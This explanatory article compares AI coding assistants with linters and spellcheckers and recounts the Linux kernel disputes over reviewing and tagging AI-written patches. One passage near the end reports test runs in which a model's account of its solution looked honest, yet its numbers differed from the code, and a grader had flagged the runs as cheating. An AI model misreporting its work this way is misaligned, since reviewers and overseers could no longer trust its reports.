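# Are AI coding assistants tools like linters and spellcheckers? The comparison and the evidence on human checking

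## Linters, spellcheckers and coding assistants, and where a person checks their work

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to write, edit or explain code on request. Developers often compare it with two older kinds of program, spellcheckers, which look for misspelled words, and linters, which check source code against fixed rules and flag violations, usually without changing the code. All three leave a person to check the output and decide what to keep. Developers disagree over whether that makes an assistant "just a tool" like the other two, and much of the disagreement is about how well people check the output.

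A small example shows what each program does. This JavaScript function counts how many students passed an exam.

```js
// Counts how many exam scares are passes. A score of 50 or more is a pass.
function countPasses(scores) {
  const total = scores.length;
  let passes = 0;
  for (const score of scores) {
    if (score > 50) {
      passes = passes + 1;
    }
  }
  return passes;
}
```

It contains three mistakes. The first line is a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips, and it misspells "scores" as "scares". The code assigns a value to `total` but never uses it. The condition `score > 50` excludes a student with exactly 50, who should pass, so for the scores 40, 50 and 60 the function returns 1 instead of 2.

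A basic spellchecker finds nothing wrong with the comment, because "scares" is an English word. A linter on its usual settings reports that `total` has a value but no use, gives the line number, and does not mention the condition. An assistant that receives the function with the request "fix this" would very probably correct all three mistakes, and might present the result like this:

```diff
-// Counts how many exam scares are passes. A score of 50 or more is a pass.
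+// Counts how many exam scores are passes. A score of 50 or more is a pass.
 function countPasses(scores) {
-  const total = scores.length;
   let passes = 0;
   for (const score of scores) {
-    if (score > 50) {
+    if (score >= 50) {
       passes = passes + 1;
```

This format is a diff, which marks each line a change adds with a plus sign and each line it removes with a minus sign. The assistant might instead replace the whole loop with a single line that does the same job. That would also be correct, but the reviewer would have to read a new function instead of three small edits.

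### How each one works

A spellchecker looks up each word of a text in a list and marks any that are missing. A second search finds suggested replacements. SPELL, which Ralph Gorin wrote at Stanford in 1971, looked for listed words that differed from the typed one by a single letter or by two neighbouring letters swapped, so "scroes" would bring up "scores". But if someone types "scares" instead of "scores", this kind of program doesn't mark it, because "scares" is also a listed word. A longer list doesn't fix this and can make it worse. For example, "baht", the Thai currency, is more often a slip for "bath" than the word the writer intended, and a spellchecker with "baht" in its list won't mark the slip. Newer spellcheckers also compare a word with its neighbours, and one of those might well mark "exam scares".

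Stephen Johnson of Bell Labs wrote the first linter in 1978, three years after he wrote the Unix `spell` command. He called it `lint`, after the fluff that a clothes dryer's trap catches without damaging the clothes. Its checks already included variables that a program sets and never uses, like `total`.

A modern linter such as ESLint, which checks JavaScript, first parses the code, converting it from a string of characters into a tree that represents its grammar. In the tree that ESLint's glossary gives for `1 + 2;`, a statement contains an expression, which has the operator `+` with the numbers 1 and 2 on either side. The condition in the exam function becomes a similar branch, with `>` as the operator, `score` on the left and 50 on the right. The linter then applies its rules to the tree. According to ESLint's *Core Concepts*, a rule checks whether code meets a certain expectation, and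 ESLint comes with hundreds of them. The rule on unused variables compares the places where the code creates a name with the places where the code reads it. The code creates `total` once and never reads it.

No rule flags `>`, because a comparison with `>` is as well formed as one with `>=`. The mistake is that the code doesn't match the exam's pass mark, which appears only in an English sentence. Some other boundary mistakes leave a pattern that a rule can match. For example, ESLint has a rule for loops whose counter moves in the wrong direction and so never reaches its limit.

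ESLint's *About* page describes linting as a type of static analysis. Static analysers look for defects in code without running it, and linters are the simplest kind. More elaborate analysers follow values from one part of a program to another and can find, for example, code that uses memory after releasing it. They also rely on general definitions of a defect, which don't include a program's specific rules, such as "50 counts as a pass".

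The language model inside a coding assistant takes in text, called the prompt, and calculates a probability for each fragment that could come next, rather than using a word list or a set of rules. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on very large amounts of text and code, then adjust them with further training on tasks, including programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. If the prompt includes the comment "50 or more is a pass", `>=` becomes far more probable than `>`. Without the comment, the model would have only the function's name and the rest of the project to go on, and if the pass mark appeared in neither, the output would be a guess at what such functions usually do. The software commonly picks fragments with some randomness, so the same request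 can produce different code each time.

Much of a coding assistant is the software around the model. Bergmann explains in *What are AI coding assistants?* (2026), an overview from IBM, which sells one, that a language model cannot open a file or run a command on its own. The assistant searches the project for relevant files and adds them to the prompt along with the developer's request. It usually also adds a rules file containing the team's coding standards, so the prompt can include the right definition of a pass even when the developer forgot to mention it. Aalto University's *AI Coding Tools and Contemporary Software Engineering*, a course text for programmers, calls the products interfaces to "probabilistic helpers" and warns students that these helpers can be confidently wrong and still sound plausible.

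### Flagging, fixing and generating

A program that only flags problems doesn't change the text, but it can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a warning about something that isn't a problem. For example, some older spellcheckers flagged "cooperation" because their dictionaries had only "co-operation". A false negative is a real problem that the checker doesn't report, such as the `score > 50` that the linter missed.

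Many of these programs also make corrections. ESLint divides its corrections into fixes and suggestions. A fix corrects a violation without changing the application's logic, for example by adding a missing semicolon, and a developer can have the linter apply all available fixes with one command. A suggestion may change the logic, so ESLint does not apply it automatically and a person has to choose it in the editor. ESLint's glossary describes even fixes as only "generally" safe.

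An assistant generates new text, even where there was no code before. It does not sort its edits as ESLint does. In the diff above, the corrected comment and the deleted variable do not affect the result, while the change from `>` to `>=` decides whether a student passes. All three appear in the same colours, so a reader has to understand the function to tell which one matters.

### Completion, chat and agents

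Developers use assistants in three main ways. In completion, the assistant proposes the next few words or lines at the cursor while the developer types, and the developer accepts them with a keystroke or click. In chat editing, the developer describes a change or asks a question in ordinary language, and the assistant answers with an explanation or a proposed edit. Developers can also hand a task to a coding agent, an assistant that also takes actions itself, such as editing many files, running commands and calling services.

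Aalto University compares similar categories of tool on one task, adding error handling to a small command-line program. A chat tool might list the program's likely failures. An assistant in the editor might suggest a local change to the function on the screen. An agent might inspect the project, run its tests and return a patch.

You can't reliably tell from a product's name which of these a developer is using. Many editors offer all three. The industry also often uses "assistant" and "agent" interchangeably. Bergmann suggests reading "assistant" as a description of the product's relationship to its user and "agent" as a description of its technical design. Most current assistants are agents in that sense. They work out steps from an instruction, run commands, evaluate the results and try again before presenting anything to the user.

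Agents can now do very large jobs. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check line by line. Dozens of agents under one researcher had written it in 11 days. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how, two months later, 1,000 agents wrote a version one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved. Each agent had a command line and a file editor, and submitted its work to a shared codebase where an automatic grader checked it. For more ordinary software, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's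 engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

Independent measurements show the same trend, but the kind of work they cover is a major limitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. By May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Those tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can score, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design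 new tests for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from its own work, and Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

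### Where a person can check

Verification means finding out whether code is right by reading, running, testing or analysing it, or by proving it correct. A developer can do this at five main points between the model producing the code and people using the finished software. In the table, committing a change means recording it in the project's history, and a pull request is a proposed change submitted for review before it goes into the codebase.

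| Checking point | What the person has to look at | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Each suggestion | A few words or lines at the cursor, or an edit in the chat | The text staying in the file |
| Each permission prompt | An edit or command that the agent is about to carry out | The action |
| The diff before commit | Every line that differs from the last recorded version | The change entering the project's history |
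| The pull request | The complete change, often with test results | The change joining the shared codebase |
| Tests before release | A list of passes and failures | The new version reaching its users |

Few changes pass through all five points where a person can check the work. Code completion involves no permission prompts, and an agent that works alone for an hour may produce a finished pull request without anyone having seen any of its suggestions. How often developers stop to check at each point can be studied through surveys and usage logs.

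A coding agent shows a permission prompt to get the user's approval before it takes an action. The number of prompts varies between products and between settings within a product. IBM's assistant, Bob, asks before most actions unless the user has exempted them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the manual for its agent Claude Code, lists six settings. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit project files without asking, for developers who would rather read the diff afterwards. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves the proposal. Another mode skips nearly all checks and, according to the manual, is only for isolated machines.

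In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. Sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans normally start in this mode, while those on Enterprise plans start in Manual. According to the documentation, auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and does not replace review of sensitive operations.

The person or model answering a permission prompt judges whether the agent may take an action. Someone can let the agent edit the file containing `countPasses` without noticing which comparison the edit contains. People can read the code itself in the diff and the pull request. A pull request normally brings in a second person, who did not ask for the change and may know things about the project that the author of the change does not. By default, auto mode leaves some room for that person's review by blocking the agent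 from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own.

Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Many teams have a server run them, along with the linter, on every pull request. The tests catch the mistake in the exam function only if someone has thought to include the boundary, a score of exactly 50. With the scores 40 and 60, the faulty and corrected versions both return the expected result, 1. An agent can write the tests as well as the code, but a person who relies on those tests still has to check that the expected results are right.

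At any of these points a person can be present and still not check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The spellcheckers that lacked "cooperation" suggested the nearest word they had, "Cupertino", the name of a Californian city. Some writers accepted the replacement, and official documents went out with references to the "South Asian Association for Regional Cupertino". A developer shows the same bias when they run a linter on `countPasses`, delete `total`, see no more warnings and assume the function is correct.

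## The argument that an AI assistant is a tool like any other

Developers who call an AI assistant "just a tool" usually know that it works differently from a linter. Their point is about rules. Software projects already have norms for work that people do with the help of machines, and on this view the same norms can cover AI. The argument goes like this:

1. Software projects have accepted machine-made changes for a long time.
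2. The person who submits a change answers for it, whatever they made it with.
3. Reviewers judge the change itself and not its origin.
4. So the norms that projects already have are enough for AI-written code.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have argued over all four steps since 2025, mostly on public mailing lists. They contribute by emailing patches, each of which is a diff with a written explanation called the changelog. A maintainer, who looks after one part of the kernel, reviews the patch and decides whether to take it. By adding a line that begins with "Signed-off-by", the submitter certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to contribute the code under its open-source licence.

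### Scripts and compilers

The kernel's history supports the first step. Kernel developers have used a program called Coccinelle for over a decade. It searches code for a pattern that the developer describes in a script and rewrites every match. The kernel's linter, `checkpatch.pl`, can correct some of the violations it finds. In July 2025 David Alan Gilbert proposed that contributors disclose automatically generated code. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who maintains software for handling kernel patches, replied that such content, including reformatted code, documentation and tests, went into the kernel all the time, and that the project had never asked anyone to declare it.

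Ted Ts'o, another kernel developer, pointed out in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026) that neural networks have helped to choose bug fixes for the kernel's stable branches since 2018. These branches are older versions that receive fixes but few new features. If Linux had to remove all code that AI-assisted tooling had helped to build, he wrote, it would have to go back to the version in Debian 8. This is a good argument against a total ban, but it is less relevant to new code, because those neural networks were choosing from changes that the kernel had already accepted.

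*Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports a broader comparison that Sasha Levin, who works on the stable branches, made in a June 2025 talk. He described a language model as the next generation of compiler. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor. Programmers once wrote in assembly, a readable form of those instructions, and some of them sneered at the higher-level languages that replaced it. They said that "real developers" did their own register allocation, which means deciding which of the processor's small storage slots holds each value. In time most developers let compilers do it and got more done. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final word on what goes into it, has used the same comparison. *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It*, published by It's FOSS, reports that he was angered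 when people said AI had written 99 percent of a project's code, because the same people had never credited compilers with writing effectively all of it.

Developers rely on compiler output that they hardly ever read. They could stop reading it because the language's definition fixes what the source code means, so they could look for most mistakes in the source. A request in English leaves much more open to interpretation. Levin himself did not treat a model's output like a compiler's. He told his audience that models make up kernel functions, and he reviewed and tested the AI-written patch he showed them.

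Tim Bird, an audience member, asked whether people might trust the models too much and let errors through. Levin agreed that models can be wrong and said that humans often are too. That is true, but Bird was asking about the people who check the output. Even if a model makes no more mistakes than a person, more of them can go uncaught if people check its work less carefully.

### A patch that two experts approved

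The patch in Levin's talk is a useful test of the third step. A language model wrote all of it, including the changelog. Levin sent it in March 2025 to Steven Rostedt, who maintains the kernel's tracing code, which records what the kernel does as it runs. By the time of the talk, the patch was already in Linux 6.15.

The tracing code had its own hash table, a structure that spreads items over numbered slots so that a program can find one without searching through all of them. The patch replaced this table with the kernel's standard one, which comes from a file called `hashtable.h`. The old code gave the number of slots, 128. The standard version needs the power of two instead, so the model changed 128 to 7. It also removed a calculation that the new version made unnecessary. Both changes were correct. The patch also replaced the line that creates the table, which had been:

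```c
static struct hlist_head event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;
```

The new line creates the table with `DEFINE_HASHTABLE`, a command from `hashtable.h`, and leaves out the `__read_mostly` marker at the end of the old line. This marker puts the table in a part of memory for data that the kernel reads often and rarely changes, which can make reading it slightly faster. The kernel has another version of the new command, `DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE`, that would have kept the marker. The changelog that Levin sent with the patch explained the move to the standard table and the new name for its size, but didn't mention the marker or AI.

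Levin missed the change even though he had written `hashtable.h`, and Rostedt missed it too. On 26 June 2025, LWN, a news site for Linux developers, published Corbet's report of the talk, and a reader pointed out the missing marker in the comments the same day.

Rostedt learned from the article that a model had written the patch. Commenting as nevets, he explained that he had overlooked the deletion because he thought the patch was Levin's own work, and he believed Levin would not have removed the marker without mentioning it. The patch had looked to him script-generated, and he had guessed that it came from a new static analyser similar to Coccinelle. He considered asking Levin but decided against it. He said he would have looked more closely if he had known that a language model had written the whole patch.

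Rostedt said this after the mistake was public, so it doesn't prove that he would have caught it, but it does show how he used what he knew about the author. A reviewer who sees a deleted word has to decide whether someone meant to delete it, and a trusted colleague's name is a reason to think so. Here the name was misleading, because Levin hadn't decided to delete the word and hadn't noticed that it was gone.

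Another reader of Corbet's report argued more generally that reviewers learn from experience which mistakes people make in good faith, and look for those. A person is unlikely to invent a whole programming interface and then write a polished, well-documented patch that uses it, but a model might. The reader added that the kernel project already considers where patches come from, since it once banned an entire university over patches that researchers had sent in bad faith.

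The mistake did little harm. One commenter called the marker "just a performance hint" and argued that a table of this size gains almost nothing from it. Under newer kernel guidance, developers should use the marker sparingly, so the patch may have been a slight improvement. The commenter also thought that a person could easily have made the same mistake, though would have been less likely to. Rostedt agreed that the marker could probably go, because speed hardly matters in that part of the code, but he would have wanted a separate patch to remove it. He called the marker a red herring and was bothered instead that he had found out about the AI from a news site.

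Levin replied that the kernel had taken patches from Coccinelle and `checkpatch.pl` for over a decade without a special tag and asked why it should start now. Rostedt answered that people who send such patches normally say in the changelog that a script made them. When he uses Coccinelle, he includes the script so that others can check whether he wrote it correctly. By his account, treating the model like Coccinelle would have meant naming it in the changelog. Ryabitsev's examples of undeclared content show that people followed this custom less consistently than Rostedt suggested, but the examples were mostly things like reformatted code, which nobody needs to check for hidden decisions.

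### Chainsaws and spoons

The surprise over Levin's patch started a long discussion, which Corbet (2025) followed through that summer in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*. Levin then pushed for a written consensus at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a meeting of senior kernel developers. According to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026), the developers agreed that a human has to be accountable for every patch, that contributors should disclose their tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions are not welcome.

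Meanwhile, Dave Hansen, a kernel developer at Intel, was drafting guidelines for all kinds of tool-generated content. He came to almost the same conclusion as the tool argument when he introduced the first draft, saying that the draft contained "fundamentally no new or unique rules" and only clarified what the community had expected for years.

Lorenzo Stoakes, another kernel developer, objected to the third version in January 2026. He argued that language models had already done damage in many areas, so they were not just another tool, and that calling them one amounted to saying the kernel was immune to that damage.

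James Bottomley replied that every tool can do good or harm, and that better tools can do more harm. He said chainsaws still count as tools even though someone can use them to deforest the Amazon. He read the guidelines as proposing only to start by treating AI like any other tool. If AI caused far more problems than it solved, the project could drop it, as it had once dropped an attempt to compile the kernel with C++.

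Discussing the comparison with other tools, Stoakes wrote that the existing norms were designed for spoons and that you would probably not want to apply them to a chainsaw.

That exchange exposes the argument's weak point. Stoakes's answer holds even if an AI assistant is fully a tool, because people already have different rules for different tools, as when a logging company hands out helmets with its chainsaws. Bottomley's version is more cautious than "existing norms suffice" because it starts with those norms and leaves the rest to be worked out from experience. But that requires someone to track how many problems AI-written patches cause, which they can do only if they know which patches are AI-written.

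Torvalds joined the thread that evening, 7 January, and called Stoakes's position "the silly one". He said there was no point in discussing AI slop (low-quality AI output) because the people who submit it would never label it, and documentation was for "good actors". He wanted a "just a tool" statement because he did not want the kernel's documentation to take sides between people who think AI is a disaster and people who think it will revolutionise software engineering.

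This is a narrow claim about what documentation can do, and it is hard to dispute. Someone who sends in code without reading it will probably not read the guidelines either. But this does not show that AI-written patches carry the same risks as Coccinelle's, and Torvalds does not argue in his message that they do. He used "just a tool" to avoid taking a position on AI, but Stoakes read it as a position, roughly that everything was the same and people could relax.

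The next morning Stoakes wrote that he had never expected a document to solve the slop problem. He wanted it to say more for two practical reasons, neither of which depends on slop senders following the rules. He feared a flood of submissions as soon as the tech press reported that the kernel accepted AI patches, and he wanted maintainers to have something to point to when they rejected such a patch. He was not against AI in general and was quite optimistic about using it to review patches.

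Torvalds's message also leaves out honest contributors who check too little or miss things. Levin, a good actor, reviewed and tested his patch but still didn't know about one of the changes in it when he sent it to Rostedt. Documentation can reach people like him, for example by asking them to disclose that a model wrote the code.

### What the kernel's rules require

The outcome of Hansen's work is the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. They apply when a meaningful amount of a contribution came from a tool rather than from one of the people who signed off on it. The examples in the guidelines include these:

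| What the tool did | Do the guidelines apply? |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling or grammar | No |
| Completed a name or some common boilerplate | No |
| Renamed a variable or reformatted the code | No |
| Applied the fixes that `checkpatch.pl` suggests | Yes |
| Changed code according to a Coccinelle script | Yes |
| Wrote a new function in a chatbot | Yes |
| Wrote the changelog, or translated it | Yes |

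Whether the guidelines cover a tool depends on how much it contributed, so some uses of AI are covered and others are exempt. A model that completes a variable name is exempt, while a chatbot that writes a function is covered, as is a linter that applies its own fixes. The guidelines therefore support comparing such a chatbot to a linter, at least one that changes code, but not to a spellchecker.

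Contributors have to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Under the guidelines, they should also disclose which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested it. If they used Coccinelle, they can include the script. If they used an assistant, they can include the prompts, or a summary of them after a long session. A reviewer can rerun a Coccinelle script and compare the result, but the same prompt may produce different code the second time.

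The guidelines let each maintainer decide how to treat a tool-generated patch. A maintainer may handle it like any other, ask for extra tests, review it with more scrutiny or at a lower priority than human work, or reject it outright. The more of a patch contributors generate automatically, the more scrutiny they should expect. If they submit a patch they can't defend, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. Stoakes had wanted a passage like this to cite.

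All this applies to Coccinelle as well as to AI, so the guidelines do treat AI like other tools. But they depart from the third step of the argument, since they let a maintainer consider a patch's origin and even reject the patch because of it.

The second document, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, deals only with AI and first came out with Linux 7.0 in 2026. An AI agent must not add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing rules, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it.

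The document also introduced a tag for patches made with AI. In the Linux 7.0 version, the example was:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

The first part names the assistant and its model. Coccinelle and Sparse, a static analyser for the kernel, follow on the same line. This puts AI next to the kernel's older analysis tools, as the tool argument does, but contributors must name the AI and can choose whether to name the older tools. They also should not list basic development tools, such as the compiler `gcc`. So whatever Levin and Torvalds think of the comparison, the kernel's developers treat an assistant differently from a compiler, because they want its use recorded in the project's permanent history.

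A later version of the Linux kernel documentation adds a nine-step procedure for assistants to follow when they find and fix bugs. The assistant must first read the kernel's rules in full. For any bug that isn't trivial, it must try to write a reproducer, a small test that makes the bug happen, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Then it must write a fix, build it, check that it works and state clearly anything it could not test. It must never send anything itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. The kernel's older tools need no such procedure, since a tool like Coccinelle cannot decide to email a maintainer.

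### The argument over the tag

Maintainers themselves soon criticized the tag. On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner complained that it had turned the kernel's history into free advertising for AI companies and that nobody could say what the details were for. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, because most people outside the core contributors ignored it. As a compromise he suggested a plain `Assisted-by: LLM` (large language model), so that reviewers would still know to be careful. Jakub Kicinski wrote the same day that he already had a script to strip the tags from patches.

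The next day Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement completely. He called the data flawed at best and said the project was collecting it for no clear purpose, according to the text quoted in Lever's reply. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, asked him to keep the requirement. In an exchange included in a message from Stoakes, Kroah-Hartman wrote that he didn't care about the model's name and that contributors could make one up. He wanted to know whether someone had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly, and he had already found this useful for many patches.

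Others wanted the tag to describe the work. According to another message from Stoakes, Laurent Pinchart thought that most people in the discussion cared mainly about how a contributor had used AI, and he suggested adding a short note such as "generate some test cases". Ryabitsev had set up an agent to add such notes automatically, listing, for example, design, code and tests.

On 22 July Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, circulated Brauner's compromise. He was nervous about applying it without a consensus and asked whether it would at least persuade the maintainers who stripped the tags to stop. The documentation now uses the simpler form, and its example reads `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse`.

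The dispute is a problem for the view that a patch's origin doesn't matter in review. Kroah-Hartman reads patches differently when he knows that a model helped, and even Brauner, who wanted no disclosure at all, acknowledged that some reviewers pay special attention to AI-written work. The dispute also confirms what Torvalds said about documentation, since many people don't label their patches and some maintainers delete the labels of those who do. DeVault (2026), in *AI in Linux*, counted just over 1,200 commits with the tag between September 2025 and 23 July 2026, but the real number of AI-assisted changes is probably much higher.

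### "Clearly a useful one"

In the middle of this, on 14 July, Torvalds made his best-known statement on the subject. By then the kernel's developers were also arguing about Sashiko, a system that uses AI to review patches. In the passage Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Torvalds wrote that Linux was "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who had a problem with that could start their own version or walk away. He called AI a tool like the others they used, "and it's clearly a useful one". He added that this might not have been so clear a year earlier, but that nobody could question it now.

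This goes further than his January message, which was about the wording of a document. In July he ruled out a ban on AI and said he would ignore people who argued against others using it. He still did not claim that AI was as safe as the older tools. In the same message he admitted that it could be painful for maintainers because it created extra work and kept finding embarrassing bugs, and he said the answer was to make the tools help maintainers. It's FOSS reported that at a conference in Mumbai that month, he said it could take hours to tell a fabricated bug report from a real one. He also withdrew his earlier estimate that AI made developers ten times as productive, which he said had been guesswork.

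Torvalds is right that the tools are useful, and his own work shows it. *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) reported that in October he published eight patches that credit Anthropic's Claude Code. They reduce the extra work that the kernel does when many threads (parallel strands of a program) read the same file. The patches go well beyond the "small, well-defined tasks" that Levin had recommended for language models 16 months earlier. In November, *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (Linuxiac, 2026) described many AI-assisted fixes in an early test version of Linux 7.4.

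None of this settles how well people check the code. Torvalds has decades of experience with the kernel and can judge a patch to it better than almost anyone, but many developers who use the same assistant know the code they work on much less well.

### Other projects, other lines

LLVM, a project that develops widely used compilers, adopted a policy in January 2026 that lets contributors use any tool they like as long as there is a human in the loop. Contributors have to read and review what the AI has written before they ask anyone else to. The comparison with compilers doesn't support the argument here either, because LLVM's developers would hardly ask people who use their compilers to read the output.

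By contrast, Corbet wrote in August 2025 that the policy of QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, essentially banned contributions generated by language models. A ban rejects the third step of the argument because it makes origin decisive. Among kernel developers, Kees Cook called a ban "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", and Mark Brown worried that people would use the tools anyway without saying so, so that reviewers would know even less than before.

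The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science research, used the spellchecker comparison in its 2023 authorship policy. Authors had to disclose text that generative AI had created for them, but not the use of AI only to improve the spelling and grammar of their own text, because that was much like using a word processor's spellchecker. The kernel's guidelines make a similar distinction. In both cases the comparison covers one way of using an assistant, and a single answer can go beyond that use. When the assistant fixes the exam function from the previous section, it corrects "scares" to "scores", as a spellchecker would, and then changes which students pass.

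### Answering for the code

The second step, that the submitter answers for the change, has held up better than the others in these disputes. Levin said in the 2025 discussion, "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do". Al Viro, a long-standing kernel developer, wanted every patch, wherever it came from, to have somebody behind it who could handle active questioning. A rule like this doesn't require anyone to detect AI. It also stops contributors from blaming the machine and gives them a reason to check their work before they send it.

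But people can take responsibility for something they can't check. The sign-off began as a statement about the right to contribute code, and a contributor usually can't know whether a model's output closely follows someone else's copyrighted work. When Michal Hocko asked how maintainers were supposed to know, Levin answered that this was the purpose of the submitter's sign-off. Corbet remarked that submitters could judge this no better than maintainers. Rostedt suggested that the sign-off should also mean that the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it. Contributors can check that, though it takes time.

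A careless patch also leaves the checking to the maintainer, even though the contributor has formally accepted responsibility for it. An assistant can produce a plausible patch in minutes, and a maintainer may need hours to find out what is wrong with it. Viro described the tools as "a force multiplier" for people who had for years been sending in machine-made patches they didn't understand. David Hildenbrand expected to deal with contributors who would pass his questions on to the model because they could not explain the code themselves.

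Employees may not be free to take their responsibility seriously. Lyude Paul, a kernel developer whose message Corbet shared in July 2026, pointed out that many people need their jobs. If the only rule is that a person must take responsibility for the code, an employee whose company wants more patches, faster, has little to cite when asking for time to review them. A more specific rule might be the only way they can do the work properly without getting into trouble with their employer.

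## What happens when nobody checks: how the tools' errors differ

A developer under pressure can take responsibility for code without reading it, and the consequences depend on the kind of tool. Unread linter warnings leave the code as its author wrote it, but an assistant's code can go into the project without anyone reading it, and then nobody knows what it does.

AI coding assistants also differ from linters and spellcheckers in other ways, though the comparison is accurate for some uses of an assistant. Automatic fixers, such as ESLint's, and refactoring tools, which reorganise code without changing what it does, fall between the two.

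### Who checks whom

A linter checks code that a person has usually written, so a developer who ignores it has still thought about the code while writing it. With an AI assistant, the tool normally writes the code and the person checks it. A developer who accepts the assistant's function without reading it has therefore neither written nor checked that code.

But an assistant can also do a linter's job. A reader of Corbet's report on Levin's talk had successfully used language models as "linters" for code and prose. Levin's system for choosing bug fixes works in a similar way. The stable kernel maintainers go through about 100 patches a day, of which perhaps five or ten are suitable. Several language models vote on each patch, and if enough vote for it, the system sends it to the maintainers. If they ignore the recommendation, the patch doesn't enter the stable kernel. The models can still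 miss an important fix, just as a linter can miss a defect.

### What ignoring the output does

A linter's warning changes nothing if nobody reads it. Similarly, a suggested code completion disappears if the developer keeps typing. But once a developer has accepted an edit, or has let an agent edit files directly, the code changes whether or not anyone reads the edit.

Many developers set their editors to apply ESLint's automatic fixes whenever they save a file, and they hardly look at the added semicolons. So developers were already letting programs change their code unread before AI assistants. With ESLint's fixes, this usually does little harm because each edit is small and follows a known rule.

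Even a plain warning can lead to a mistake if someone obeys it without thinking. Suppose `countPasses` should have returned the share of students who passed, but its author forgot to divide by `total`. The warning that `total` is unused is then a clue to the missing division. A developer who just deletes `total` clears the warning without fixing the mistake.

Teams can also make a linter hard to ignore by having the server reject any pull request that contains a violation. Human review is sometimes less binding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate, where a rejection stops the change, from an advisory review, where the change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection.

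### Fixed rules and sampled text

A linter gives the same warnings every time for the same code and settings. If a rule is wrong, it is wrong in the same way everywhere, so a team that notices can turn it off, and the linter's developers can correct it for all users. A Coccinelle script also applies the same rules throughout, so a reviewer who studies the script and checks a few of its edits has good reason to trust the rest. When an assistant makes 200 similar edits one by one, a few correct edits are weaker evidence that the rest are correct.

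Removing the model's randomness wouldn't solve this. A model that always picked the most probable fragment would give the same answer to the same prompt, but a small change in the wording or the surrounding files could still lead to different code. Reviewers also couldn't study a short list of rules instead of the output.

A developer who needs 200 similar edits, for example, can get some of the advantage back by having the assistant write a Coccinelle script instead of making the edits itself. The script may be wrong, but a person can check it once, and it applies the same rules to every file.

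### Stated rules and unstated intent

A developer who gets an ESLint warning can read in the documentation what the rule requires, look at the line and decide whether the warning is right. To judge the assistant's change from `>` to `>=`, the developer has to know the exam's pass mark.

A command to a refactoring tool states everything the developer wants done. If a developer asks an editor to rename `countPasses` to `countPassingScores`, the result should be the same program with the new name. These tools can also make mistakes. For example, they normally miss a function name that the program assembles from pieces of text while it runs, but developers know about this weakness and can search for such cases.

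The comparison is fair for requests that specify the change almost as completely as a rename does, such as "replace every call to this function with a call to that one". A request like "fix this" leaves much more for the model to fill in.

An assistant can explain its changes, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match the code. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reading test runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. At first the grader seemed wrong, because the model's account of its work looked honest. Someone who read only that account would have approved the solution, but the account's numbers differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

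### One line or hundreds

A linter's warning points to a particular line, while an assistant can return hundreds of new lines with nothing to show which are wrong. Another reader of Corbet's report, a programmer, described an Excel tool that a colleague had made with AI. The code was eight pages long, about half of it comments, and the programmer's own version took two. He still thought it was brilliant that a colleague who hardly knew programming could produce a working demonstration of what he wanted. The demonstration only had to run, but anyone checking the code for regular use would have had to read all eight pages.

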